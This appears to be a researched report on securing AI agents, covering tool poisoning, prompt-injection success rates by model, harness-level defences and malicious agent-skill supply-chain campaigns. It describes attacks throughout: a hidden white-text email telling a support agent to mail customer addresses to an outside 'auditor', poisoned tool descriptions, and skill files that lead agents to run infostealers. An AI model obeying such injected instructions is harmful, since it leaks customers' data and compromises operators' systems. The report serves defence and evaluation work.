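An attacker can also cause tool misuse without using instructions or flattery. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) study an attack they call "cognitive poisoning", in which a malicious tool gives plausible answers while the agent is trying it out and does harm only when the agent makes a particular kind of call. In one of their examples, a search tool turns harmful when the agent uses it to export results with cross-checking and citations switched off. The tool behaves normally on other calls, so no single reply has to look suspicious.

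To test defences, Yan and colleagues turned 1,753 tasks from five existing collections into pairs of cases, one malicious and one safe, with the same task and a tool that looks the same from outside. After checks by two human auditors, the benchmark contains 1,970 episodes. In each episode, a program probes the tool by requesting a normal response, checking whether identifiers and checksums match, and running a consistency test in a sandbox. A guard then receives the record of these probes and the agent's proposed final call, and must allow or reject the call.

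The main score starts at 100 and cannot fall below zero. It drops by two points for each percentage point of malicious calls the guard allows and by 1.5 points for each percentage point of normal calls it rejects. A guard that allows every call or rejects every call therefore scores zero.

| Guard | Malicious calls allowed | Normal calls rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard, using Mistral-7B | 4.2% | 5.0% | 84.2 |
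| Word-frequency classifier, same input | 9.1% | 17.7% | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 22.2% | 80.4% | 0 |
| ToolShield, an existing defence | 100% | 0% | 0 |

VISTA-Guard, the method Yan and colleagues propose, turns the probe results into counts, such as the number of warnings or mismatched identifiers, and adds a summary of the final call. A small language model then estimates the risk from the counts and the summary. A guard needs both kinds of evidence. A version that used Llama-3.1-8B and was given only the final call rejected 89.0% of normal calls.

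The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.4, which did very poorly, because VISTA-Guard and the classifier had trained on episodes from the same benchmark and GPT-5.4 had not. OpenAI has also released newer models since. On 9,216 episodes from two other collections, VISTA-Guard rejected a quarter of the normal calls and its score fell to 56.9, not far above the word-frequency classifier's 50.3. ToolShield had allowed every malicious call in the main test but allowed only 8.3% of those in these episodes. So the ranking depends a good deal on how the researchers built the episodes.

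The malicious tools in the benchmark also left clues. In one worked example from the paper, two of the three probes show that a checksum has changed. A more careful attacker would make sure that the tool passed all three, leaving the guard with little evidence except the final call, which was not enough on its own. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who adapt to the defence.

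The experiment measures how well guards perform, not how often agents encounter such tools or are deceived by them. It shows why a tool's good behaviour during a trial is limited evidence about the tool. For an important tool call, an operator can compare the tool's answer with a source its provider doesn't control. For example, if a tracking service reports that a parcel has arrived, the shop can check with the carrier before refusing a refund.

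### How often injections succeed on 2026 models

Measurements of prompt injection go out of date within months. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models have replaced both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, includes a later comparison of how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

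| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.8. If every attempt had the same independent 0.2% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured 2.0% is lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones add little.

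Anthropic published this comparison and its own models ranked highest, which is a reason for some caution. However, TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the test with the security company Gray Swan, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The test has 28 scenarios and a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work in many situations.

A fixed set of attacks is easier to resist than an attacker who adapts to the target. VentureBeat reports that an automated adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The 7.03% is about fourteen times the rate for Opus 4.8 on the fixed set, though part of the gap may come from the different tasks.

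Fifteen attempts is also a small number for someone attacking a public web form. Results from an older model give some idea of what more attempts can achieve. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, according to VentureBeat. In a graphical interface, the same kind of attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Safeguards lowered the last figure only to 57.1%. A single attack success rate is therefore nearly meaningless without the setting and the number of attempts.

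OpenAI publishes its own measurements, which use different tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the malicious text arrives through a tool. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attacks. These percentages are shares of the attacks OpenAI tried, not the likelihood that a company using the models will suffer a breach.

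### Whether training can solve the problem

The case for training has become much stronger in 2026. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser test scenarios, an area where Opus 4.8 had been weak. More capable models don't automatically become more robust, since GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 on the shared benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness. Developers who work on the problem seem able to reduce it a lot.

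Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an impressive result, but the true rate may not be zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of 1% would still produce no successes more than a quarter of the time. They aren't a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the testers left out. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. In their own competition, successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

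Schneier believes prompt injection is impossible to prevent in the general case, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Model developers don't rely on training alone. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that the success rate of these attacks drops to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

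Jing and colleagues would focus mainly on the system around the model. They argue that agents become safer when the software enforces clear boundaries between instructions, data and actions, instead of leaving the model to infer them from text. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions one such design, Microsoft's FIDES, which uses fixed rules to control where information may flow and is meant to block indirect injections. Such rules are appealing because they still apply when the model has been fooled.

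Such rules also block some legitimate work. An agent that may not send anything out after reading a stranger's email can't reply to that email. A rule about outgoing data also would not have prevented the missed contract deadline, because the agent in that scenario only had to mark a message as read and leave it out of a summary. A model that resists the instruction may be better protection against that kind of harm.

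The two sides disagree mostly about how much a small remaining success rate for injections matters, which depends on how many attempts attackers can make and how much harm one success does. At 0.2% per attempt, an attacker who sends the same text once to agents at 5,000 companies can expect about ten successes. That may be tolerable if the agents can only draft replies, but not if they can export customer databases. Operators whose agents have that kind of access should assume that some injections will succeed.

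Some attacks would work even against a model that never followed an injected instruction. The false answers in *Trust No Tool*, for example, contain no injected instruction. Rankiteo's *AI Workflow Identity Hijacking Lets Attackers Steal Sensitive Data Without Prompt Injection* gives a second-hand account of another example, which Noma's researchers described in September 2026. An outsider sends an ordinary-looking request to a support inbox or a web form, and the agent answers it with company data that the outsider has no right to see. The agent is doing its normal job, and the fault lies in the workflow, which lets the agent use the company's access to answer an outsider's request.

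## Limiting what tool calls can do and testing the limits

When a prompt injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent is able to do. An operator can determine much of that in advance by limiting which tools the agent can use, what values it can pass to them and where their output can go. The same limits help against the agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent can't delete records through a database account that lacks permission to delete them.

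The shop's support agent reads customers' emails, looks up information in the customer database and replies. Its first version has two tools. `run_sql` runs any query through a service account that can read and change every table, and `send_email` sends any text to any address. The operator's standing instructions to the model include the line "Only discuss a customer's own orders."

A stranger writes to ask about a lamp delivery that is late. The sender has added a paragraph below the signature, in white text on a white background, claiming that the courier is auditing deliveries and that the support system must send the names and addresses of all customers with open orders to audit@parcel-check.example. To follow this instruction, the model would need only one query and one email, both of which the harness allows.

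### Fewer and narrower tools

The operator starts by listing every tool the agent can call, the credential each one uses, and everything that credential gives access to. The list does not prevent misuse by itself, but the later steps depend on it. It takes some hours to make and goes out of date whenever an MCP provider adds a tool. It is also misleading if it records what a tool is for instead of what it can do. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI, its terminal-based coding agent, warns in *Allowing and denying tool use* that a shell command can do anything the user's account can do. An entry that reads "shell" therefore covers installing packages, deleting files and pushing code.

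Next, the operator removes whatever the task doesn't need, a practice security engineers call least privilege. Copilot CLI has one setting that hides a tool from the model and another that leaves it visible but denies its use. A denial overrides every permission, including saved approvals and the option that allows everything. Hiding is tidier because the model doesn't waste calls on tools it can't use. However, if a user lists both available and excluded tools, Copilot CLI ignores the exclusions.

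If a tool is removed, someone must do the rare tasks that need it by hand, and after a few of them there will be pressure to restore it. The restriction may also not apply to every part of the system. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a November fix for subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. Before the fix, the tool list in a subagent's configuration file did not take effect if the file contained no prompt.

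The support agent needs to read orders and send replies, so the operator replaces its two broad tools with narrow ones. `get_orders` takes no arguments, and the harness works out the customer from the ticket, so the model can no longer request data on all customers. `reply_to_ticket` takes only the text of the reply. Jing and colleagues recommend this kind of boundary in software.

Narrow tools take time to develop, since each new kind of question may need another one. A narrow tool can also have broader access than it needs. If `get_orders` still connects through the old service account, a bug in its code can expose every table. The new tool needs its own account, with permission only to read orders.

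### Checking arguments outside the model

Some tools need risky arguments, such as the amount of a refund. For these tools, the operator writes a policy, and ordinary code checks each call against it before the harness executes the call. Limiting refunds to the price paid would stop the 480-euro refund on the lamp, and subtracting earlier refunds from that limit would also stop a second full refund on the same order.

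*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) derives such a policy automatically from the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. Its code treats a tool as read-only if its name and description begin with verbs like "get" or "search", and as a write tool if either begins with a verb like "send" or "pay". It refuses tools it can't classify. A planner, which sees only the user's request and the tool documentation, must commit to the write calls before the agent reads any tool result. The code then allows a write only if every recipient, amount, object or destination exactly matches a value in the request or one the user has confirmed.

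This also helps with the shop's two customers called Martin. An attacker could create an order whose label matches the user's words, "the Martin order", so that the agent picks the wrong one. In 104 tests, this attack succeeded 49 times against undefended agents and never against agents with CapLite, because they can't use an order number in a write unless the user has stated it.

The drawback is that the agent must stop and ask whenever the right value appears only in something it has looked up. An outside check can also break and block legitimate work. Until a fix in November, according to Releasebot, an invalid terminal name could stop Copilot's configured checks from running, which blocked the tool calls. Failing closed is the correct behavior, but it still holds up the person waiting for the agent.

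CapLite treats the user's request and the tool descriptions as trusted, but in a support inbox the request is a stranger's email. This email contains the full address audit@parcel-check.example, so a rule that accepts any recipient named in the request would let the agent send the customer list there. For the support agent, the recipient has to come from the customer's account or the ticket's sender field. Operators who copy a policy from another system need to check whose text the policy treats as trusted. CapLite also restricts only who receives a message, not the free text in it.

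### Reversible and irreversible actions

Checks on arguments will miss some harmful calls, so the operator goes through the list of tools again and marks each action as reversible or not. Saving a draft or archiving a record is reversible, but sending the draft isn't. Whether a deleted record can be restored depends on the backups.

Often the easiest improvement is to make an irreversible action reversible for a while. The harness can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes, or mark records as deleted and erase them a month later. Customers then wait a little longer, and the shop stores data it meant to delete. The protection fails if the agent can also empty the archive or alter the backups, or if nobody notices the mistake before the waiting period ends.

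Read-only operations deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Copilot CLI allows them without asking, which is reasonable for searching a folder of code. But a request for a web page can leak data through its address, as the image request in ForcedLeak did, and nobody can recall data once it has left the company. Xu and colleagues tested this with injected text that told agents to fetch an attacker's address using a read-only tool. The attack worked on undefended agents in 85 of 168 attempts. It still worked in 69 attempts against IPIGuard and 21 against Progent, two defences that let read-only tools through. CapLite, which checks the destination even when the tool only reads, stopped every attempt.

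### Approval by a person

The harness can pause and ask a person to approve any action that nobody can undo. This prevents a harmful call only if the person sees what will happen and has a reason to look. The request should therefore show the actual command or recipient, taken from the call itself. Releasebot records that Copilot's shell approval prompts in some connected editors showed a description of the command instead of the command itself until GitHub changed this in November 2026. A user could have approved "clear the cache" without seeing which directory the command named.

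An approval can also cover more than the user meant. The same notes describe a flaw involving MCP servers whose names matched one of Copilot's own permission types. When a user approved such a server's tools for the session, the approval also covered Copilot's built-in requests of that type, such as shell commands. GitHub's documentation also describes saved approvals, with options like "don't ask again in this repo". These spare the user some prompts, but approval of one harmless file write can then apply to a different write weeks later.

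People who see one harmless request after another may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. CapLite's tests allow a rough estimate of how many requests a strict argument policy produces. The need for confirmation accounted for 8 to 12% of failed tasks, or about 6 to 9% of all tasks. At a shop with 500 support conversations a day, that would be 30 to 45 requests, which one employee could read properly. If the harness required approval for every outgoing email, there would be 500 or more, and most people would soon approve them without reading. The estimate comes from benchmark tasks and mostly small models, so a real shop should count its own requests.

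The shop can also measure fatigue directly. It can occasionally insert a test request that staff should refuse, such as a refund on an order it has already refunded, with the payment service disconnected, and count the approvals. If staff approve more of these test requests and spend less time reading requests, that is a sign to cut the number of requests by narrowing tools further or making more actions reversible.

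Users who are tired of approval prompts can also turn them off. GitHub (2026) describes an autopilot mode in which Copilot executes tools and iterates without asking for approval. For settings that allow everything, GitHub strongly recommends an isolated environment, where the agent can reach only what the user is willing to lose.

### Outgoing traffic, volume and spending

A fooled agent that has read private data still needs a way to send it out. The harness, or better the network around it, can refuse connections to any address that isn't on an approved list. It can also remove images and unknown links from the agent's answers. These limits would have blocked the route that ForcedLeak used at Salesforce if someone had also removed the expired domain from the list. The main drawback is upkeep, because the list can fail when entries go stale. It can also fail when it includes a service where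 anyone can open an account, since the attacker can receive the data there.

Limits on volume deal with harm that builds up over many calls. According to NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.55*, a copy of GitHub's release notes, Copilot throttles a tool called `vote_memory` within each response and each interaction to prevent "runaway voting bursts". A cap on refunds would have stopped the agent that retried after every timeout. Caps are hard to set well because legitimate traffic on the day before Christmas can look like an attack, and a patient attacker can stay under the limit. Even a cap of 20 customer records an hour lets 14,400 out in a month. A cap per conversation does even less if the attacker can open a thousand conversations, so the shop also needs a daily cap across all of them, with an alarm set well below it.

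### The same attack on both versions

After these steps, the support agent's policy looks like this.

| | First version | Limited version |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Any table | Orders of the customer on the ticket |
| Database account | Reads and changes everything | Reads orders only |
| Recipient | Any address the model writes | The address on the account, or the sender if there is no account |
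| Content | Anything | Plain text, with links only to the shop's site |
| Refunds and address changes | Possible through `run_sql` | The agent drafts them and an employee approves |
| Volume | No limit | One reply per incoming email, with a daily total |

The stranger's email arrives again, and the model again believes the hidden paragraph.

| What the model tries | First version | Limited version |
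|---|---|---|
| Collect names and addresses | `run_sql` returns the whole list | `run_sql` doesn't exist, and `get_orders` returns nothing because the stranger has no account |
| Mail them to the "auditor" | `send_email` sends the list | `send_email` doesn't exist, and `reply_to_ticket` reaches only the stranger |
| What the log shows | Two successes | Two "unknown tool" errors and a strange reply |

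The model did equally badly in both versions. In the second, its mistake produced a confusing email and two log entries that somebody can investigate.

A different attack still works. The attacker could send a real customer a cheap gift and put a false support telephone number in the gift message, with a note telling the agent to pass it on. When the customer asks about the parcel, the agent reads the message along with the order and may repeat the number. The reply goes to the right person and contains no link, so every rule in the table allows it. The shop could hide gift messages from the agent, but then the agent couldn't answer questions about them. The existing limits also prevent the agent from helping a customer who writes from a new address or sending a copy of the reply to the customer's accountant.

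### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the harness

The first version's prompt had a rule against the leak. A prompt rule makes some model outputs less likely, but other text can outweigh it, and it can drop out of the context when a harness summarises a long conversation. A harness rule is code that runs on a tool call after the model writes it, so the rule applies even if the model never read it. Prompt rules remain useful for things code can't check, such as tone or whether a reply promises a delivery date.

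In July 2026, GitHub changed how Copilot CLI enforces plan mode. When GitHub (2026) introduced the mode in January, it said that Copilot would analyse the request, ask questions and build a plan before writing any code. NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.71-2*, another copy of the release notes, reports that plan mode now refuses any call to a built-in tool that would change the workspace. The agent "can no longer" edit files or run shell commands that change things while planning, which implies that it could before.

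Cursor, a competing coding agent, had a similar problem. In the forum thread *--plan flag in CLI executes changes instead of planning only*, a user of a February 2026 version reports asking for a plan and finding a new file on disk. Someone replied that this was a known issue. The user points out that it matters for scripts that rely on `--plan` not to change anything.

GitHub's July note also exempts MCP and external tools from plan mode's restrictions. Plan mode blocks the built-in tool for opening a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project, but the agent could still open one through an MCP server that has its own tool for that. GitHub gives no reason in the note. A likely one is that GitHub knows what its built-in tools do, but the harness has only the developer's description of a third-party tool. Blocking all MCP and external tools would also stop the agent from looking things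 up through MCP while it plans.

Users who want planning to change nothing can limit which tools Copilot can use. Its option for naming the available tools disables all others, so a session started with only the built-in tools for viewing and searching files cannot call MCP tools.

GitHub had to adjust the boundary even for built-in tools. NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.74* reports that plan mode later allowed planning files in the session's own folder but still blocked "clear file mutations" elsewhere. The word "clear" matters because a harness can't always tell from a shell command whether it changes anything. One example is `npm run db:push`, the command that changed the production database at Replit. Releasebot reports that in November GitHub also corrected a feature that approves some requests automatically. In plan mode, it had been approving actions like installing packages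 before the user had approved the plan.

### Isolated planning against poisoned descriptions

Argument policies like CapLite's rely on honest tool descriptions. *Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what to do when some descriptions are poisoned. In its example, the description of a backup tool says that the agent must email the account details to a given address before making any bank transfer. The agent sends the email without ever calling the backup tool.

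Their defence, Tool-Guard, keeps two lists of tools and updates them as the agent works. Every tool starts on the ordinary list. When the model proposes a call, a language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far, and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. Neither check uses the tool descriptions. If the proposed email fails, Tool-Guard moves the email tool to a separate list and asks the model to plan again, once with each list. When the model considers the email tool, it no longer sees the backup tool's description, which urges it to send the details. The email tool stays available in case the user does want to send something.

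Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 office-style tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded on 10.3% of tasks without the defence and on none with it. They also had an automated attacker called PAIR repeatedly rewrite the poisoned description to get past the checks. Its success rate was 15.5% without the defence and 2.1% with it.

A further experiment removed parts of Tool-Guard to see what each contributed. With only the checks, GPT-4o resisted as many attacks as with the full system, but it completed only 26.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 58.8%. So the checks block the attacks, and the isolated planning lets the agent continue its work afterwards. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed 55.7% of tasks with only the checks and 72.2% with the full system.

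Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and providers charge for, and took about 3.7 times as long. In the banking tasks, the average time rose from 4 seconds to 15, which is acceptable for an email but annoying in a live chat. The checks are language models, so they can make mistakes. Because the models in the experiment are old, the result is weak evidence for the success rate on any current agent, though it is decent evidence for the method.

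### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is stricter about what untrusted text may influence. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), one model sees the trusted request and writes a small program containing all the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy.

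Suppose an employee asks the agent to send a customer their invoice, and the program takes the recipient's address from the customer's latest email. An injection in that email can't add a step because the program already exists, but it can change the address. The address is labeled as coming from an email, so a policy can block sending invoices to it.

Both parts are necessary. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was rerun on the model MiMo-v2.5 with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent became far less useful. The paper also reports that another design, RANDORI, achieved near-perfect security with no loss of usefulness, which would be a considerable advance if other researchers can repeat the result.

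Xu and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, running 15 open-weight models through AgentDojo, 13 of them small enough to run on a good laptop or a single graphics card. In Progent, IPIGuard and DRIFT, the agent's own model writes the policy, plan or checklist that the code then enforces.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 13,935 | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Tokens per task |
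|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 435 | 40.1% | 35.7% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 214 | 35.7% | 34.9% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

CaMeL and CapLite stopped nearly every attack, but the agents lost more than half of their usefulness. Part of CaMeL's loss came from small models failing to write a program that ran, which happened in 68% of cases on Granite-4.2-8B and about 3% on Gemma-4-12B. A company with a stronger model should expect to lose less, though these tests don't show how much less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adds that someone must first document the output format of every tool, because the program is written before anyone has seen the output. The paper regards this as a modest, one-time job.

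The middle rows show the risk of letting an agent write its own limits. Progent's policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models, and under attack they also blocked between 25% and 77% of the agents' attempted write calls. Larger models didn't write better policies. Among the Qwen3 models, attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest, because the larger models were better at following the injected instructions.

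Tracking data also has limits when a user tells an agent to read a file and do exactly what it says, because an instruction injected into the file is then part of what the user asked for. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that CaMeL treats one such case, a payment directed by a document, as outside its scope. Another case was counted as a successful attack although the agent had only quoted hotel reviews word for word, as a user might well want. Microsoft's FIDES also excludes that case. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes these as limits of the whole approach, and it is hard to imagine a label that would fix them.

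### Reading a test

An operator can test many harness rules without a model by sending a forbidden call straight to the harness, as though an injection had already succeeded, and checking whether the harness blocks it. A deterministic rule gives the same result every time, so one test per case is enough until somebody changes the rule or the tools. The operator should also send legitimate calls, because a harness that blocks everything would pass a test made up only of forbidden ones.

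Testing anything that depends on a model's judgement takes many trials, because a low failure rate can produce no failures in a short test. Suppose an agent resists 300 independent attacks. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. At 95% confidence, then, 300 trials without a failure rule out only rates above about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this threshold. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

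Small failure rates add up over a long run. If each call has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in 200 independent calls is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. At 1% per call, it is about 87%. An agent could pass the test with 300 attacks and still be more likely than not to fail at least once during an afternoon of frequent attacks.

Tool-Guard's result of no successes on 97 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. When Shi and colleagues ran the experiment five times with the same model, the average was 0.82%, or roughly four successes in 485 attempts, so the zero was partly luck.

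In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the logo of an email signature, so that the text appeared only when one of the agent's tools decoded the image. Their defence labels all decoded content as untrusted and blocks sensitive calls that such content has influenced. Data leaked in 100% of attacks without a defence, in 62.5% with a keyword scanner and in none with the labels. But they tested only 24 attack texts, and as a statistical sample, no leaks in 24 trials would still be consistent with a true leak rate of nearly 12%. The mechanism is stronger evidence that the defence works, because it blocks calls based on where the content came from, whatever its wording. The defence also blocked some legitimate tasks at first, when agents completed only 67% of them. This rose to 100% after the researchers added an audited way to clear trusted content.

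A defense can get a perfect security score because the agent does too little to be misused. No attacks succeeded against DRIFT on four of the 15 models in Xu and colleagues' comparison, but those four completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. Averages can also make a defense look less secure than it is on most models. Of CaMeL's 20 failures, 17 came from a single small model, which failed in about 1.8% of attempts, while the other 14 models together failed about once in 4,300 attempts. Operators should look at the results for the setup closest to their own.

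Attackers who adapt undermine both calculations. The first is valid only if the 300 trials are a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, and they aren't once an attacker like PAIR searches for exceptions. The second is valid only if calls fail independently. Suppose the 0.1% rate exists because one wording in a thousand works every time. Someone who sends wordings at random would rarely hit it, but an attacker who has found it will succeed on every later call and can sell it to others, so the 18% no longer applies. A test is more useful if the attacker gets a full description of the defence and a fixed number of attempts, and the testers report that number with the result.

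## Vetting tools, skills and packages before an agent uses them

The limits on the shop's support agent depend on tools that the shop's own developers wrote. When the operator installs a component from outside, a stranger wrote it, and it usually runs with the agent's permissions. Vetting means checking such a component before installing it and again whenever it changes.

Suppose the shop wants its agent to lay out invoices the way its accountant likes them. A public marketplace lists several skills for this, and one command installs any of them. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners built to stop them* reports that one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills within months of the format appearing in late 2025. Most came from the community, and nobody had vetted them.

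### Look-alike names

The simplest way to get people to install a malicious skill is to give it a name they trust. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* explains that skill names are not tied to an owner, and anyone can call a skill "official" or "verified". In early February 2026 the security company Snyk found a skill called clawhub on ClawHub, the marketplace for the open-source agent OpenClaw. The skill posed as the marketplace's own tool for managing skills. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that after the skill disappeared from the marketplace, a variant named clawdhub1 was still available and had almost 100 installations.

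Other attackers do this in bulk. Island, another security vendor, counted about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in one operation. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers for products such as Gmail, WhatsApp and Docker.

### ClawHavoc: malware as a setup step

The ClawHavoc campaign placed more than 300 malicious skills on ClawHub in early 2026. According to gentic.news, the vendor Koi Security checked 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign.

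Every skill has a main instruction file, SKILL.md, which the agent reads when it loads the skill. In the ClawHavoc skills, SKILL.md listed fetching and running another program as a routine setup step that the agent had to complete first. That program was an infostealer, malware that stole browser logins, passwords from the system's keychain, SSH keys (which give access to servers) and cryptocurrency wallets and sent them to the attacker.

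OpenSourceMalware describes what is probably the same wave. It found 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January and another 386 published between 31 January and 2 February. They posed as automated cryptocurrency trading tools, whose users are likely to have wallet keys on their computers. All of them used the same control server, which suggests one group was behind them.

The malware was stored elsewhere, so the warning sign was in the instructions. Someone who read them would at least have had reason to ask why a trading skill needed a separate program from an unknown source.

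### The skills.sh campaign: clean copies altered later

In the summer of 2026, an attacker copied real skills on skills.sh, a marketplace that belongs to the cloud company Vercel, let the copies gain users and then changed them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which targeted users of two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
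|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker creates a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai, imitating the real paperclipai, and copies the whole Paperclip project |
| 5 July | The copied skills appear on skills.sh, still identical to the real ones |
| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository but leaves the skills clean |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a malicious setup document in seven places, and the skills reach eighth place on the marketplace's trending list |
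| 13 and 20 July | The attacker publishes two related packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python; defenders spot the first in under two hours and the second within one |
| 1 August | Zenity finds the skills, which are still trending |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The harmful command was in the setup document, which the agent was supposed to open only if Paperclip was not yet installed. That document also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and steered agents away from the real package. The layout was not a warning sign, because honest authors also split skills into several files so that the agent reads only what it needs. Some of the skills didn't contain the command and instead referred the agent to another skill that led to it.

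An agent that followed the document downloaded and ran an infostealer. On a Mac or Unix machine, the infostealer searched 127 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets.

The marketplace's counters showed more than 1.7 million installs across the whole family of skills. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know the number of victims, and a person who installed six of the skills could be counted six times in that total. Zenity sells security products for agents and was preparing a conference talk on the subject, but Vercel and GitHub acted on its report, and others had independently reported the PyPI packages.

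The same attacker's packages lasted an hour or two on PyPI before somebody noticed them, while the altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks. Removing the skills from the marketplace did not remove installed copies, which users have to delete by hand, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Zenity also found dozens of other harmful or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that somebody seemed to be holding for future attacks.

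Pinning the skills before 11 July would have kept the clean version, but anyone who first installed and pinned them on 12 July would have pinned the malware. The install counters suggest that most installs belong to the second group, since the trending list showed only 46,600 installs across six skills on the day of the change.

### AIR's test skill: a page changed after review

A skill can also turn harmful without any change to its own files. In June 2026 the security company AIR demonstrated this with brand-landingpage, a skill that offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. AIR asked the maintainers of a skill collection on GitHub to include it, and they accepted after a few days (The Hacker News, 2026). The skill then appeared under the collection's roughly 36,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and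 designers.

The skill contained no setup commands. It sent the agent to a documentation page for Stitch at an address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

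In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill's file, which instructs the agent to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install whatever is missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same instructions for a new tool that is still changing. The only thing wrong was the documentation's address, and to notice that, a reader would have to know or look up where Google keeps its documentation.

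The most widely quoted result is that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Here is what stands behind that and AIR's other claims.

| AIR's claim | What others could check |
|---|---|
| The skill got into a well-known collection | Hoppe traced the request, the review and the file on GitHub, where the file was still available on 23 September 2026 |
| Scanners passed it because the harmful part was on an outside page | The Hacker News says the named scanners do judge only the submitted files, and that others had independently demonstrated the blind spot |
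| It reached about 26,000 agents | Nothing: the count comes from messages that only AIR received |
| Some of these ran on corporate accounts | Nothing |
| AIR could have taken full control of every agent | Nothing, and the damage would have depended on what each agent could access |

AIR used the same write-up to promote the managed skills marketplace it was launching. *Partnering with Air*, by AIR investor Sequoia Capital, later repeated the figure as "more than 26,000 agents" without a caveat or new evidence. The true number could be much smaller, but the method would still work.

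### Abandoned repositories and dead links

An attacker can take over an outside page after a skill has linked to it. Skills often refer to repositories and websites that their owners later abandon, and a stranger who can register the old name then controls whatever the skill fetches from there. Academic researchers demonstrated this with seven abandoned repositories that skill indexes still listed. The takeover affected 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

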